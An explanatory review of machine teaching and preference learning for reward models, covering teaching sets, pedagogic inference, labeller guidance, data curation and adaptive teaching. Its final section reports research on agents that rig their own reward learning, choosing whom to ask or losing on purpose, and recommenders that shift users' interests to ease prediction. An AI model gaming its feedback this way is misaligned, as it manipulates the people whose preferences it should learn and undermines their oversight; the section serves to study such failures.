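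However, car prices are extremely simple to teach. A conference reviewer of the paper by Suh and colleagues doubted that such hints were feasible in realistic tasks, because nobody could describe an example target to the teacher. General advice, such as showing a case on each side of a boundary, might still help.

Left to themselves, people often teach in ways that the theory of minimal sets doesn't predict. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which people taught a robot whether it could grasp an object with one hand. The participants used three strategies, one of which started with easy cases and moved to harder ones, whereas an optimal set for a threshold contains only the hardest cases.

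*Pedagogical learning* (2017) looked at a more complex target, regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of text and not others. People chose examples in clusters, so the order and grouping of the examples carried information. A learner that treats each example as an independent draw ignores this information, and an algorithm adapted to use it learned better.

### What shared control guarantees

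Suh and colleagues also derived how many labels each arrangement needs in the worst case. Let T be the size of the smallest teaching set for the target, and let Q be the number of queries the active learner needs on its own. T is never larger than Q. B is the number of those Q queries that the learner makes during blind search, before it finds its first positive example.

| Who chooses | Optimal teacher | Teacher who gives at least one example from each positive region | Any other teacher |
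|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | T | No limit | No limit |
| Learner alone | Q | Q | Q |
| Person first, then learner | T | T + Q − B | T + Q |

A person who chooses all the examples may never finish teaching, because someone who shows only acceptable prices never rules out a higher threshold. Someone who stops too early leaves the robot with several possible thresholds. When the robot chooses the examples, the person's skill as a teacher makes no difference.

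Under shared control, the person gives up to T examples. If these form an optimal set, only one hypothesis is left and the learner asks nothing. Even if they are useless, the learner can ask what it would have asked without them, so it needs at most Q more labels. The total is at most T + Q, no more than twice what the learner needs alone.

In the experiment, the worst case was therefore 16 labels for the threshold task and 30 for the interval task. A person whose four examples included even one acceptable price needed fewer than 30 in the interval task, because the learner could then bisect on either side of that price. This takes at most 10 queries for the lower limit and 8 for the upper one, or 22 labels including the four examples. Everyone who included an acceptable price finished with fewer than 26 labels.

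The same argument works if the person may give any fixed number of examples, k, before the learner takes over. The total is then at most k + Q, so a useless teacher wastes at most k labels. This version is more useful for preference learning because nobody knows T for a neural reward model. But the bound is useful only if the active learner is good, and in several of the RLHF experiments active selection did no better than random selection.

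### Why wrong labels break the guarantee

The bound on shared control assumes the target is still in the version space when the learner takes over. Suppose the person mistakenly enters $18,000 as unacceptable. The learner then asks only about lower prices, is told each time that they are acceptable, and settles on a threshold of $17,999. It stays within the bound on labels but gives the wrong answer. No reply contradicts the mistake, so more questions of this kind wouldn't reveal it. If a wrong label contradicts another, no hypothesis fits them all, and the learner has no way to determine which label to drop.

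Such mistakes were common, even though the task was clear and had a right answer. People gave wrong labels in 3.5% of cases overall, 2.2% for examples they entered themselves and 4% for the learner's queries. Suh and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to a question that someone else has picked. The researchers excluded 59 of the 481 participants for giving at least one wrong label. In the worst-affected group, which answered 26 queries about the range, 19 of 39 people made a mistake. If everyone had an independent 4% chance of error on each query, 35% would answer all 26 correctly. In this group 51% did, so the errors were probably concentrated in certain people.

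Giving the learner control therefore protects against a poor choice of examples but adds labels that are more likely to be wrong. Some participants realised they had made a slip, and Suh and colleagues propose showing people their earlier labels so they can correct them. The learner could also ask again about the examples the person chose, which would catch slips of attention but not misunderstandings.

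If a learner fits a Bradley-Terry model instead of eliminating hypotheses, a single wrong label shifts its estimate but doesn't exclude the target, so the learner can recover with more data. T + Q is then too low a count, because it omits the repeated labels needed to average out errors.

### What the choice of an example reveals

In these bounds, the learner uses only the example and its label. A person who is being taught can also ask why the teacher chose that example. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations, where h is a hypothesis and d is the example or set of examples shown:

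P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right hypothesis, and α sets how strongly. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit that hypothesis. The learner applies Bayes' rule, taking into account how a helpful teacher would choose. The teacher's and learner's equations depend on each other, so one way to solve them is to start with random choice and apply them in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

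A scenario from Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, shows what this does. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and wants to find out whether walking on the grass is too. It starts with even odds and then sees a person take the pavement. If the person isn't trying to teach, they would take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed, and always if it weren't. The probability that grass is allowed falls to

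(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

Now suppose the person is teaching, with α = 1. If grass is allowed, walking on it would make the robot certain that it is, while taking the pavement would leave the robot's belief at 1/3. The teacher therefore chooses grass over pavement in the ratio 1 to 1/3, or 75% of the time. A robot that expects this and sees the person on the pavement puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%. Another round of the same reasoning lowers it to 14%, and further rounds bring it towards zero. The same choice of pavement is therefore stronger evidence that grass is forbidden when the robot assumes it is being taught.

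People seem to teach and learn somewhat like this. In one experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 18 students marked points to show someone else the position of a rectangle. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they placed inside it were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were in the band closest to the edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle tended to draw the rectangle with those points in its corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

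Another experiment kept the examples the same and changed only what people were told about where they came from. People saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. They accepted a narrower range when they believed a teacher had chosen the lines than when they believed the lines were a random sample.

These findings may explain some of the apparently poor teaching of car prices, because some participants were perhaps teaching well for a human learner. Two opposite corners are enough to teach a rectangle to a learner who assumes a helpful teacher, but a learner that relies on the labels alone needs six examples to be certain. Similarly, "$1,260 is acceptable" and "$1,360 is acceptable" would tell most people what the range is. The robot would still consider every wider range possible, so Suh and colleagues would count the teaching as unfinished.

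### When the learner wrongly assumes it is being taught

If the person on the pavement wasn't teaching anyone, the right probability was 1/3, and a learner that makes these stronger inferences is badly overconfident when it puts the probability near zero. A learner that takes a teacher's demonstration at face value makes the opposite mistake and is too cautious.

Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake is at least as costly. They call people and robots "pedagogic" if they teach or expect teaching, and "literal" otherwise. Let U be the result that a person and a robot achieve together, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Then

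U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because teaching means choosing actions that work at least as well with a literal robot as ordinary behaviour does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

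Milli and Dragan then tested the result on existing data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, people only had to score points. In the other half, they knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score.

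As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. But that second result contradicts the first inequality, which assumes the robot has the right model of how people teach.

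One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so in the expected way. The pedagogic model described only 70% of people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

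A better model of people's behaviour didn't fix the problem. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the demonstrations much better than either alone, but a robot that used the mixture inferred rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, yet it gives the true goals a lower joint probability, 0.125 against 0.148. (The paper prints a wrong exponent for the second number, but the conclusion holds.)

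Ordinary reward models are literal in this sense, because they fit every comparison the same way, no matter who picked the pair or why. That loses information when an expert has chosen a revealing case, but it is the safer default when the data mix deliberate teaching with routine labelling. Labellers may also start teaching without being asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a system.

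### Changing how people answer

Developers can try to get people to answer the way the learner's model of people assumes, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with a simple driving game. They taught people its scoring rules (minus 1 for each move, plus 1 for a coin and plus 50 for reaching the goal) and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

People could judge a stretch of driving in at least two ways. Most RLHF methods assume they compare partial return, the number of points scored along the way. They could instead compare regret, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A car that collects a coin while driving away from the goal can have both the higher partial return and the greater regret. Without any intervention, people's answers tended to fit regret better.

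Showing people the partial return or the regret of each stretch made their answers fit that measure significantly better. This is only a proof of concept, because in practice nobody can display a reward that the system has yet to learn. The other interventions don't need that information:

| Intervention | Intended measure | Did answers fit it better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
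| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, answering in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, answering in another | Regret | No | Yes |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Each of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the smaller effects are uncertain. People who were trained to calculate regret and then moved to a new game reported more difficulty concentrating, so the process seems to have tired them. The first row shows that answers can fit the learner's assumption better and still produce a worse reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because partial returns contain too little information to identify the reward in that game.

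Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted people's answers towards regret, although the question was meant to make them consider where a path was likely to lead.

These results matter most for tasks with many steps. When people compare two single replies from a chatbot, the different measures largely coincide. But the experiments show that teacher education can work for labellers too, and rewording a question takes almost no effort.

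### Checking comparisons instead of inventing them

People can also influence what a model learns by curating existing comparisons, keeping some, correcting others and discarding the rest. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a separate reward model often scored the rejected response above the chosen one in UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, and in HelpSteer, which used averaged ratings. Such disagreements identify pairs worth checking, though they don't show whether the dataset or the reward model is wrong.

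In the largest test of curation, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. First, people verified a relatively small set under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled many more pairs, guided by similar human-verified pairs in their instructions. Finally, reward models trained on the results filtered the rest automatically.

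The process resembled mixed-initiative training because the learner's mistakes partly determined which pairs were labelled next. When the current reward model ranked a verified pair wrongly, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs for labelling. It fetched only one when the model ranked the pair correctly with 90% confidence.

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding another 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial set did not produce a better reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared ways of checking the same random sample of public pairs. Checking by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the initial reward model, and checking by people raised it by 2.3. Checking removes pairs, so the checked sets were smaller than the unchecked one, which put curation at a disadvantage in the comparison.

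Human attention alone doesn't explain the gain. In a further experiment, the same annotators worked under three conditions:

| What annotators had | Gain over the initial reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 3.2 points |

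Each condition used a different set of pairs, and the reward models trained on these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before curation, so the first gain could be noise. People who only read two responses and pick one may add very little, which is a problem because much preference data is collected this way.

People and models also labelled more accurately together than apart. On questions with fairly objective answers, language models alone agreed with the verified labels 75% of the time, and people without language models 81%. Language models guided by human curation reached 87%, or 93% when they also saw similar verified pairs. On subjective questions, the corresponding figures were 63%, 76%, 77% and 84%. The comparison somewhat favours the guided models because the verified labels came from people who had used such tools.

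This kind of curation is slow but affordable. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each label cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

The annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial comparisons, and they discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. This makes the labels more consistent but removes many of the cases on which people disagree. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that most of the benchmark pairs they looked at also had a clear winner. We therefore learn little from the scores about how the reward model handles requests where reasonable people would want different answers.

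## Teaching that adapts to the learner's current state

In the curation system of Liu, Zeng and colleagues, the reward model's mistakes partly determined which comparisons people and language models labelled next. An adaptive teacher responds to the learner like this at every step. This takes extra work, because the teacher has to keep inspecting or testing the learner, and with some learners adapting saves no examples.

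### When watching the learner helps

Chen and colleagues study a learner that holds one hypothesis at a time from its version space. After each example, it moves to the remaining hypothesis it ranks highest. How much a teacher gains from observing the learner depends on whether this ranking changes with the learner's current hypothesis.

If the learner has no preferences or follows a fixed ranking, the teacher has to rule out every other hypothesis that the learner doesn't rank below the target. Those hypotheses are the same whatever the learner guesses, so a teacher who prepares all the examples in advance needs no more of them in the worst case than one who watches the learner's guesses. Watching helps only if the learner happens to guess the target early and the teacher sees that it can stop.

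Observing the learner also doesn't help if the learner is fully predictable, because a teacher who knows the starting hypothesis and the update rule can work out every later state in advance. Adaptivity can help in the worst case only if the learner's next move depends on its current hypothesis and there are ties, so that the teacher can't predict which of several equally preferred moves the learner will make.

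One of their examples meets both conditions. The learner believes that the positive cells of a grid form two separate rectangles. One rectangle is correct, but the other, a strip of 15 cells in a row, should not be there. The learner prefers to keep two rectangles and to move as few edges as possible.

The teacher marks the middle cell of the strip as negative. The learner can exclude that cell by moving either the left edge or the right edge past it, which leaves at most seven cells. An adaptive teacher sees which side the learner kept and marks the middle cell of that side, which leaves at most three. A third example leaves at most one cell, and a fourth removes it.

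A teacher who can't watch the learner needs all 15 cells. If the teacher omits one, the learner can respond to each example by moving the edge on the opposite side of that example from the omitted cell, so its final rectangle still contains that cell. For a strip of 1,023 cells, the adaptive teacher needs 10 examples, while the teacher who can't watch needs all 1,023.

People behave somewhat like this learner. Chen and colleagues asked 215 online workers to draw rectangles around the positive cells and then changed which cells were visible. When people had drawn two rectangles but one would now also fit, they kept two 89% of the time. The interface may have encouraged this, since adjusting a rectangle was easier than starting again.

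In another experiment, 200 workers learned a target from examples on a grid of 64 cells. The adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples than a non-adaptive teacher who always eliminated the most hypotheses. The gap was large when people started with two rectangles and had to end with one, as in the strip example. When the target had two rectangles, the non-adaptive teacher did nearly as well, because 12 examples are enough to determine both positions.

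Neural networks meet the first condition, because gradient descent makes small moves from the current parameters. But the data and the random seed determine each update, so a teacher who could simulate the training would not need to watch it. Nobody can plan the best examples for a large network that way, so adaptive teaching is probably useful in practice because watching the network replaces a calculation the teacher can't do.

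### How short a sequence can be

A teacher can gain from the order of the examples even without observing the learner. The relevant measure is again the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 because a single point can get either label, but no threshold makes the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because no interval contains the outer two of three points without also containing the middle one.

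The VC dimension largely determines how many random examples a learner needs, and theorists have long tried to relate it to how many examples a teacher needs. For learners that follow a fixed ranking of hypotheses and get all their examples at once, the best general bound known in 2020 grew with the square of the VC dimension. In *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove a linear bound for teaching one example at a time. For any finite class of VC dimension d, there is a learner that a teacher can lead to any target in at most d steps. This learner's preferences depend on both its current hypothesis and its version space.

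The proof divides all hypotheses except the learner's current one into groups. Each group has a VC dimension of at most d − 1 and its own point, on which all its members disagree with the current hypothesis. The teacher shows the point that belongs to the target's group, with its correct label. This refutes the current hypothesis, and the learner moves, following its preferences, to a hypothesis in the target's group. Teacher and learner then repeat the procedure within that group. After at most d steps the VC dimension is 0, so only one hypothesis is left.

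The Warmuth class, a standard test case, has ten hypotheses on five points. A learner with a fixed ranking needs three examples for the hardest target, but a learner with the best preferences that depend on its current state needs only one for every target. Five points with two possible labels make ten labelled examples, and Mansouri and colleagues assign each to a different hypothesis.

This looks a lot like the numbering scheme that Goldman and Mathias's test for collusion rules out. Mansouri and colleagues extend that test to sequences by requiring that once the learner's preferences single out one hypothesis, the learner keeps it as long as new examples agree with it. Their scheme passes, but they also show that no scheme that passes can make the number of examples needed arbitrarily small. If the class contains every possible labelling of 100 points, each of the 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses needs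 its own sequence of examples, so some sequences must contain at least 13 examples because there are too few shorter ones.

We can infer little about existing learners from this result, because Mansouri and colleagues construct the learner's preferences to obtain it. In their construction for the linear bound, the learner's next hypothesis is also always predictable. A teacher who knows the starting hypothesis could therefore plan the whole sequence of examples in advance, so the saving in examples doesn't depend on observing the learner.

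### Teaching a learner that also asks

Suh and colleagues tested shared control in which the person teaches first and the learner asks afterwards. Wang and colleagues instead have the teacher and learner take turns in every round. The learner asks for a label, and the teacher answers and adds an example.

If the teacher can show any example and chooses optimally, the total number of labels is at most twice the teaching dimension. The teacher can use its turns to present the smallest teaching set, and the learner adds only one question, possibly useless, for each of the teacher's examples. When exactly one of 1,000 points is positive, two labels are enough, whereas a learner on its own may need 999.

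Because the best sequence is hard to compute, Wang and colleagues also study a greedy teacher, who always adds the example that eliminates the most hypotheses. With this teacher, the learner can need more labels than it would alone. In their example, with numbers filled in, 12 hypotheses are left after the learner's first question, and 11 of them are wrong. Without the teacher, the learner next asks the question that splits the 12 evenly, which removes six. One more question removes the other five wrong hypotheses, so the learner needs three labels in all.

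The greedy teacher instead follows the first question with an example that removes eight wrong hypotheses, leaving three wrong ones and the target. The learner's next question splits these four evenly, and the teacher has to add another example to remove the last wrong one, for a total of four labels. The teacher's first example was the best single choice, but it led the learner to a worse question. If the teacher had just supplied the label the learner was about to ask for, the total would have stayed at three. The greedy teacher does save a round, since its four labels take two rounds and the learner's three labels take three rounds.

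Wang and colleagues also consider teachers whose examples must relate to the question, such as a similar image with the opposite label. Under this restriction, a greedy teacher can do far worse than an optimal one. In one constructed case, the greedy teacher needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of hypotheses, while the optimal teacher needs four.

Simulations on two sets of insect images were more encouraging. A greedy teacher that could choose any image always reduced the average number of labels. But when the teacher could choose only from a small set of images closest to the query or furthest from it, the learner usually did better alone, because the extra image added little to what it learned from the query.

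### Writing new problems from a student's mistakes

*DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) directly tests adaptive teaching on language models. A large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, looks at a smaller student model's mistakes and writes new maths problems that target them. The student then trains with DPO on comparisons between its own right and wrong solutions.

The student attempts each problem eight times. The teacher also solves it, and a rule-based program, the verifier, checks the student's final answers against the teacher's. If some attempts are right and others wrong, one right attempt and one wrong attempt form a comparison, with the right one preferred. A problem that the student always solves or never solves gives no comparison.

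Let p be the chance that a single attempt is right. If the student makes K independent attempts, the chance that all are right is p^K and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^K. Otherwise the attempts include both kinds, so the chance of a usable pair is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 99.2% at p = 0.5, 33.7% at p = 0.95 and 7.7% at p = 0.99, where p is the student's chance of solving the problem on each attempt. A fixed problem set therefore yields fewer comparisons as the student masters it. The formula is symmetric, so problems the student solves 1% of the time are just as unproductive as those it solves 99% of the time. But the curve is fairly flat in the middle, with a chance of 83% even at p = 0.8, so the teacher doesn't have to judge difficulty very precisely.

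DIAG starts with problems on random topics and at random levels of difficulty. After each round, it measures the share ρ of problems that gave a usable pair. It then chooses topic and difficulty at random for a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the next round's problems, so it searches more widely when usable pairs are scarce. With 3,000 problems per round, that is 615 random problems if ρ is 0.59 and 255 if it is 0.83.

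The other problems are based on the student's mistakes. DIAG picks a topic, favouring those that have often given usable pairs. A topic with two problems and two usable pairs may have done well by chance, so the method pulls the scores of rarely tried topics towards the overall average. Within the topic, it picks a recent problem with mixed results. A problem that the student solved in four of eight attempts is four times as likely to be picked as one it solved in seven. The teacher receives the problem and a wrong solution, writes down what the student misunderstood, and writes a new problem that tests the same point.

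In one case, the student had to integrate 1/x² from −1 to 1. It applied the standard formula and answered −2, without noticing that the function is never negative and goes to infinity at 0. The teacher then asked for the integral of 1/(x − 2)² from 1 to 4. The same mistake gives −3/2 here, and a student who has only learned to be careful around 0 will still make it.

Chen, Tian and colleagues compared DIAG with two fixed sources of problems: NuminaMath, an existing collection, and a set the same teacher wrote in advance, knowing only the topics and difficulty levels. Each student trained for seven rounds with the same total number of attempts. The table gives average scores on eight maths benchmarks.

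| Student | Before training | Existing problems | Fixed teacher-written problems | DIAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.4 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.9 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 37.4 |

Adapting to the student added 1.5 to 1.9 points over the same teacher using a fixed set. The differences are small and have no error bars, but the order is the same for all three students. Results on individual benchmarks are less consistent. On MATH500, for example, Llama scored 48.2 with DIAG and 50.8 with the existing problems.

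For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, experiments with parts of the method removed suggest that most of the 1.9-point gain came from showing the teacher what the student got wrong. When DIAG steered the topics but the teacher saw no mistakes, the average was 51.3, only 0.4 above the fixed set. Showing the teacher the failed problem raised the average to 52.1, and adding the student's wrong solution raised it to 52.8.

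The parts that spread the problems across topics also appeared to help. The average fell to 51.9 without the random problems and to 51.8 without the adjustment for rarely tried topics. But about two thirds of the first drop comes from one small competition benchmark, AMC23, where the score fell from 63.1 to 58.1, so that drop could easily be noise.

In a separate run of ten rounds with the same student, the share of problems that gave a usable pair rose from about 0.59 to 0.83 with DIAG and gradually fell to around 0.55 with both fixed sets. At 3,000 problems per round, that is roughly 2,500 usable pairs with DIAG and 1,650 with either fixed set.

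DIAG's students might have done better only because they had more comparisons to train on. To check this, Chen, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 comparisons from each source. The model scored 50.7 with DIAG's comparisons and 49.0 with those from existing problems, so DIAG's lead shrank from 3.1 points to 1.7. A version of an older method, LLM2LLM, reached 50.1. It also generates new problems from failed ones, but it doesn't show its teacher the wrong solutions or adjust the topics according to how many usable pairs they yield. DIAG's comparisons therefore appear to be somewhat better as well as more numerous.

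Here, "preferred" means correct, and the verifier replaces human judgement. The verifier is only as reliable as the teacher's own answers. In the integral example, the paper gives 0 as the answer of a student who has understood the point, but the integral diverges. An error like this could spread to the student. If the student usually solves a problem correctly but occasionally makes the same mistake as the teacher, DPO will reinforce the mistake, and the teacher will receive a correct solution as the error to diagnose.

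Chen, Tian and colleagues leave open whether the method would work where no program can check the answers. In that setting, the comparisons wouldn't run out, because a person or a judge can usually pick the better of two responses, but more of them might be between responses of nearly equal quality.

The curation system of Liu, Zeng and colleagues is a partial counterpart to DIAG that uses human and judge preferences, but it looks up existing comparisons, whereas DIAG's teacher writes new problems. Writing new prompts for a reward model would be a natural next step, but each would need new responses and a label from a person or a judge, which costs far more than running a verifier.

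### A teacher who sees only test results

DIAG's teacher learns about the student only from its attempts at problems. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) measures how much such a limited view hurts teaching by comparing two teachers in a driving simulator. Both show the learner demonstrations of good driving, from which it infers a reward function.

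An all-knowing teacher can see the learner's reward weights and calculate how any demonstration would change them, so it picks the demonstration that brings the weights closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations this teacher needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. They assume that the learner can represent a good enough reward and that some available demonstration always moves the weights in nearly the right direction.

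The other teacher knows neither the weights nor the update rule. After every five demonstrations, it tests the learner by having it drive five times from each starting point. It then demonstrates the drive on which the learner's reward differs most from its own.

The simulator had eight kinds of road, with five lanes of each. The learner could already avoid cars and stones, but it had to learn to keep off the grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of the carpool lane. The all-knowing teacher brought the learner's weights to the target fastest, but the testing teacher was much faster than random demonstrations. On roads with a carpool lane, the testing teacher closed the gap in reward faster than the all-knowing one, because it chose demonstrations by reward rather than by distance between weights.

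These results count only demonstrations, not the test drives the teacher watches. With 40 starting points, the testing teacher watches 200 test drives for every five demonstrations it gives. That is easy in a simulator, but if a person had to watch each drive, the saving in demonstrations would not be worth the time.

The testing teacher failed when the learner couldn't represent the target. In this version, driving in the carpool lane earned a point if no police were there and lost five if they were. The learner's reward was a weighted sum of separate features, so it couldn't express a penalty that depended on the combination of carpool lane and police. Because the learner made no progress on those roads, they always showed the largest gap, and the teacher kept choosing them. Overall, the learner ended up worse than with random demonstrations. Once Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner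 a more flexible reward function, the testing teacher was again much faster.

A large error therefore doesn't show that the learner is ready to correct it. DIAG partly guards against this mistake by building new problems only from ones the student sometimes solves. A problem the student never solves lowers its topic's score instead of leading DIAG to build more like it.

### Features the learner cannot see

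The learner in the carpool example could see the lane and the police but couldn't combine them. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018), the learner can't see some of the relevant features at all, so perfect demonstrations may be the wrong ones to show.

Their example has five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent must move one cell left or right at each step. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. But the learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to match how often the teacher is there. Going to the left-hand end and alternating between the last two cells there matches just as well, but earns an average of −0.75 per step.

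The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and then alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. This policy earns only 0.25 per step, but its mirror image loses only 0.25 per step. If the teacher can't tell which version the learner will adopt, the mediocre demonstration has a better worst-case result than the perfect one.

Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk to measure this problem. They scale the true reward weights w to a length of 1 and take the part that lies in directions the learner can't see. The length of that part is the teaching risk ρ. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on everything it can see, then

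gap in true reward ≤ ρ × ‖μ(teacher) − μ(learner)‖

where μ is the expected total of each feature, with later steps counting for less. A risk of 0 means that the learner sees everything that matters, so matching the teacher is enough. In the five-cell example the risk is 1, the maximum, because the only cell the learner can see has a weight of 0. If it could also see the right-hand end, the risk would fall to 0.77, and if it could see both ends, to 0.45.

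More demonstrations don't change the risk, because they don't let the learner see anything new. Haug and colleagues therefore also let the teacher reveal features, for example by adding a sensor to a self-driving car. At each step, the teacher chooses the feature that reduces the risk most.

Reward models for language could have a similar problem. A labeller who looks up a source may prefer the accurate answer, but the reward model is given only the two texts. If the accurate answers also tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length. Comparisons in which the shorter answer is the accurate one would make this less likely, but the model would still need the source in its input to check the facts.

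## How each side can exploit its control over the examples

Bad questions and bad teaching can come from self-interest as well as ignorance. A teacher may want the learner to acquire preferences that differ from those of the people the learner will serve. A learner that is rewarded for satisfying preferences may get more reward by learning ones that are easy to satisfy.

### A learner that chooses whom to ask

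Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. If the answer is "banker", the child can earn a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the child can earn only 1. The value of asking each parent depends on what the child expects them to answer:

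| What the child expects | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. Learning is unriggable if the agent's behaviour doesn't affect which reward function it should expect to learn, on average. If P(R | π) is the chance of learning reward function R under policy π, then at every stage

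Σ P(R | π) · R is the same for every policy π

Rigging can be worthwhile even when the answers are uncertain. If the mother answers "banker" 60% of the time and the father 50%, asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, compared with 5.5 for asking him. The child would give up as much as 0.9 in reward to ask her, even if she knows no more than the father.

In the riggable case in the table, the child would ask the mother even with a penalty of 1 for doing so, because 9 is more than 1. Yet the penalty makes asking her worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss once its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

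An agent can still exploit an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

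Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents were certain to answer "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed formally undecided between the careers and took the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 although the correct value was −0.1. When a separate coin toss determined each parent's answer, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but received 2.45 on average, since the parents disagreed half the time.

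The proposed remedy is to have the agent pursue the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. The agent's actions can't change what she would have answered. In the coin-toss case, this version earned 5.0. However, designers have to choose the default and define what counts as asking in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs can be rigged, which is awkward because developers often want human feedback so that they can make corrections along the way.

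### Which learners have this incentive

A reward model is trained to reduce its prediction error, not to earn the rewards it predicts. It can do this by predicting better or by making the data easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms find the second way.

In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other's variance falls to zero at the next step. If both variances start at 1, predicting 0 for both numbers gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the second number's error, for a total of about 1.25.

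Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to make their own data easier. Each update depends only on how the current prediction affects the current error, and the benefit of easier data comes one step later. Population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often did produce this behaviour. It selects learners after many steps, so it favours those that have made their own data easier. In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and further.

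Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

An ordinary reward model with a fixed selection rule therefore probably won't learn to choose easy comparisons. But a developer can create the same problem by trying several selection rules and keeping the one whose model has the lowest error on the comparisons that rule selected, since a rule that selects easy comparisons will make its model look accurate. Testing every model on the same random comparisons avoids this.

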